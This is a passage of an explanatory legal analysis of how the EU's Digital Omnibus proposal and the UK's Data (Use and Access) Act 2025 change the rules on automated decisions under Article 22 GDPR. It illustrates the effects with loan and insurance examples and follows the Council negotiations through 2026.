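Many of the rights described so far depend on Article 22 GDPR, which bans automated decisions with three exceptions. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU laws on data, privacy and cybersecurity. The rewrite is only a few lines long, and a summary of the package in the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* doesn't mention it. The United Kingdom had already passed a law that loosens the same rule before the Commission made its proposal.

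### Two changes to one article

The Commission's wording appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). (The Council represents the member states' governments, and a different country holds its Presidency every six months.)

| | Article 22 now | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A person has a "right not to be subject" to an automated decision | A company may make one "only where" one of three conditions applies |
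| Contract | The decision must be necessary for the contract | The same, even if a human could make the decision |
| National or EU law | Allowed with safeguards | Allowed with safeguards |
| Explicit consent | Allowed | Allowed |

Replacing the right with a list of permitted cases changes less than it seems to, because a rule that forbids automated decisions except in three cases permits the same decisions as one that allows them only in those cases. The words "only where" in the new opening leave little room for the Munich judges' suggestion that a person has to object first, so the change would settle that dispute in the individual's favour.

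The new form is still a concern. EU courts generally interpret exceptions narrowly, but a bank could argue that a list of permitted cases need not be interpreted as narrowly.

The proposal also contains what looks like a drafting mistake. The right to contest, in Article 22(3), applies to the contract and consent cases "of paragraph 2", but the Commission moved those cases into paragraph 1 and left paragraph 2 empty. A court would surely work out what the legislature meant, but a refused applicant shouldn't have to go to court to settle the point.

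### A loan that a clerk could have handled

The change to the contract exception has larger effects. In their 2018 guidelines, the data protection authorities say that automation isn't necessary for a contract if the company could reach the same goal in another effective but less intrusive way. For a loan application, the alternative is usually to have a clerk assess it.

Suppose a small bank gets 40 loan applications a week, and a clerk needs 15 minutes for each. That takes ten hours a week, so the bank can hardly argue that it needs software to decide. An online lender with 4,000 applications a day would need 1,000 hours of work a day, or 125 full-time employees, so it has a much stronger argument. If both use software alone to refuse the applicant with the false €640 debt, the small bank has probably broken the law, but the online lender may not have.

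Under the Commission's proposal, both lenders could rely on the contract exception. The applicant could no longer argue that the refusal was unlawful because a clerk could have made the decision. She could still ask for human intervention and contest the decision, and the consumer credit directive would still entitle her to a review. She would lose more protection under the proposal if she had applied for a phone contract or an insurance policy, since that directive doesn't cover them.

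The change also matters less in Germany, where section 37a already allows automated decisions based on scores if the company meets its conditions.

The clerk might not have helped her. He would have seen the same €640 debt in the bureau's report that the software used, and he had no additional reason to doubt it. He would have been more useful to the applicant who missed a bill because she was in hospital, since he could have phoned her and asked why.

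Under the new wording, "necessary" would exclude very little. A lender always has to decide whether to lend before it signs a contract, and it would no longer matter whether a person or a machine could make that decision. The word might still limit which data a lender uses. A German bureau, for instance, would still struggle to show that its score is necessary for a loan, because the new wording addresses whether a person or a machine decides, not whether the lender could use a payslip instead of the score.

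### The case for the change

The Commission's stated reason is legal certainty. Today a bank has to guess how many applications it must receive before automation becomes necessary, and it learns that it guessed wrong only when an authority or a court disagrees. The complaint is fair, since the small bank in the example might pass that threshold just by growing.

Lenders can also argue that human review is too slow and expensive for small purchases. The German parliament estimated that reviewing a score would take 15 minutes at €34 an hour, or €8.50. That is a minor expense on a €3,000 loan, but it is 14% of the price of a €60 purchase that a customer wants to pay for next month. The customer would also have to wait at the checkout during the review. Requiring human review would probably end many such purchases.

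The Commission says the package preserves the existing level of protection. Its best argument on Article 22 is that anyone who wants human review can still get it after the decision, so employees spend their time on the cases people dispute.

### What the critics want to keep

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, calls Article 22 a key safeguard against harmful automated decisions. In *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026), EDRi warns that the package could make such decisions easier to justify when a lot is at stake, such as when people apply for housing or credit. It also objects that the Commission didn't carry out a proper impact assessment.

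EDRi could reply to the Commission that review on request reaches few people. The German parliament assumed that only 5% of people with a less than positive score would contest it. If that is roughly right, clerks who review on request would look at five of every 100 refused applications, compared with all 100 if they had to decide every case. People who don't know that their file contains an error are unlikely to request a review.

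But a clerk with 100 files to review may spend thirty seconds on each and confirm what the computer suggests. Five careful reviews could correct more mistakes than 100 quick ones. Which system protects people better depends on how many of them ask for a review, and neither side has given figures for that.

The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, took a middle position in a joint opinion on the package, adopted in February 2026. The German government quoted a recommendation from the opinion in its comments in the Council of the EU's *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules* (2026). Under the recommended wording, a company could automate a decision even if a human could also make it.

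The Commission wanted a company that can choose between several equally effective automated solutions to use the less intrusive one. The wording Germany attributes to the two bodies differs only in omitting "automated", so a lender would have to compare the software with a clerk as well as with other software. This would bring back part of the old test, but how much depends on what "equally effective" means, because a lender will point out that a clerk takes 15 minutes and the software takes a second.

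### Dropped in February, back in June

The Council Presidency's text of 20 February 2026 left Article 22 unchanged. EDRi welcomed this in March in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), but still wanted the EU to reject the whole package. Germany was less satisfied, and in its comments of 19 March it asked for recital 38 to state that the possibility of a human decision doesn't rule out automation, though it did not ask for a new Article 22.

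By 22 June the Presidency had reopened the article. The draft in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) keeps the "right not to be subject" to an automated decision and moves the three exceptions into the same paragraph. It also corrects the reference in the provision on the right to contest. But recital 38 contains the sentence about human decisions that Germany had asked for.

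This compromise favours lenders more than it appears to, because it keeps the familiar wording of the right but gives lenders the interpretation of "necessary" that they need. Recitals aren't binding, but courts use them, as the Court of Justice did in the SCHUFA case.

Another part of the package could affect people who contest a refusal. The Commission proposed letting companies refuse access requests, or charge for them, when someone abuses the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. A credit bureau might try to use this against an applicant who wants her file as evidence for a lawsuit against a bank. At present she doesn't have to give a reason, as the Court of Justice confirmed in 2023 in a case about a patient's request for his dental records (C-307/22). The February text is safer for her because it requires the company to demonstrate an abusive intention, for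 example by showing that she offered to withdraw the request in return for some benefit.

### Where the proposal stands

The member states didn't adopt the June draft. According to EDRi, a group led by Germany and Poland blocked it, and some governments thought it didn't go far enough for business. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* ("The Council backs away from simplifying GDPR rules"), the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv complains that the package is a step in entirely the wrong direction.

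The governments' ambassadors agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October 2026, after another failed attempt on 7 October (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Most of the public argument was about cookies, trade secrets and training AI on personal data. White's list of the main changes to the GDPR, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, doesn't include Article 22. The June draft is therefore a useful guide to what governments might accept on automated decisions, but not proof of what they agreed in October.

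The European Parliament has no position yet. Its committees for industry and for civil liberties share responsibility for the proposal, and members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the political camps still disagreed widely in early October. Rudl reports that Parliament should settle its position in February 2027, and only then can it start negotiating with the Council.

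National leaders had called for agreement on all such packages by the end of 2026, but only the part on AI, which delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules, has become law. As of December 2026, Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form, and someone refused a loan can rely on it.

### The United Kingdom's new default

After leaving the EU, the UK kept the GDPR, including Article 22, as national law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with four new ones, Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Companies may now generally make automated decisions with significant effects if they provide safeguards. They still need an ordinary legal ground for using the data, but legitimate interests will often be enough. A British lender doesn't have to show that automation is necessary for the contract, so for most loans it no longer matters whether a clerk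 was available to make the decision.

The company must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. If the applicant with the false debt lived in Leeds, a bank could lawfully use software to refuse her, but it would have to let her put her case to a human afterwards. Under a separate British rule on consumer credit, a lender that refuses an applicant because of a credit bureau's information must say so and name the bureau, so she would know which bureau to contact about the €640 debt.

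The UK Act defines an automated decision more clearly than the EU's text does. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. The rules therefore still apply to a bank whose loan officer approves whatever the score suggests.

The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gave similar advice in its AI guidance before the Act. It said reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation, consider all the available data and have the authority to reject the recommendation. The ICO has also long used an online decision to award a loan as an example of an automated decision. A lender that follows this advice must either pay for its staff to have enough time and information to disagree with the score, or accept that its decisions are automated and offer the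 safeguards.

The law is less certain for credit bureaus. The Court of Justice decided the SCHUFA case after the UK had left the EU, so British courts may take the ruling into account but don't have to follow it. A UK bureau could argue that only the lender makes a decision. This matters less than it would in Germany, because the applicant can still demand a review from the lender, but she may find it harder to get the bureau to explain its score.

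The government can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement and which effects are significant. It could use them to settle whether a high car insurance premium is an automated decision with significant effects, which EU law leaves open. That would give drivers and insurers a clear answer, but a minister could equally use the power to exclude premiums from the rules.

### Health data in the United Kingdom

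The UK kept stricter limits for decisions based even partly on sensitive data. A company may automate such a decision only if the person has explicitly consented to the use of the data, or if there is a substantial public interest in using the data and the decision is necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

If a lender's software analyses bank statements and marks an applicant down because of regular payments to a clinic, the decision is partly based on health data, and legitimate interests are no longer enough as a legal basis.

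Life insurers can justify using health data more easily than lenders can, because British law specifically allows its use in insurance where a substantial public interest requires it. But an insurer that relies on the contract must still show that the automated decision is necessary. If the insurer sends other applications to an underwriter, this could be difficult to show for the man with the mistaken note about arrhythmia, because an underwriter could have decided his application too.
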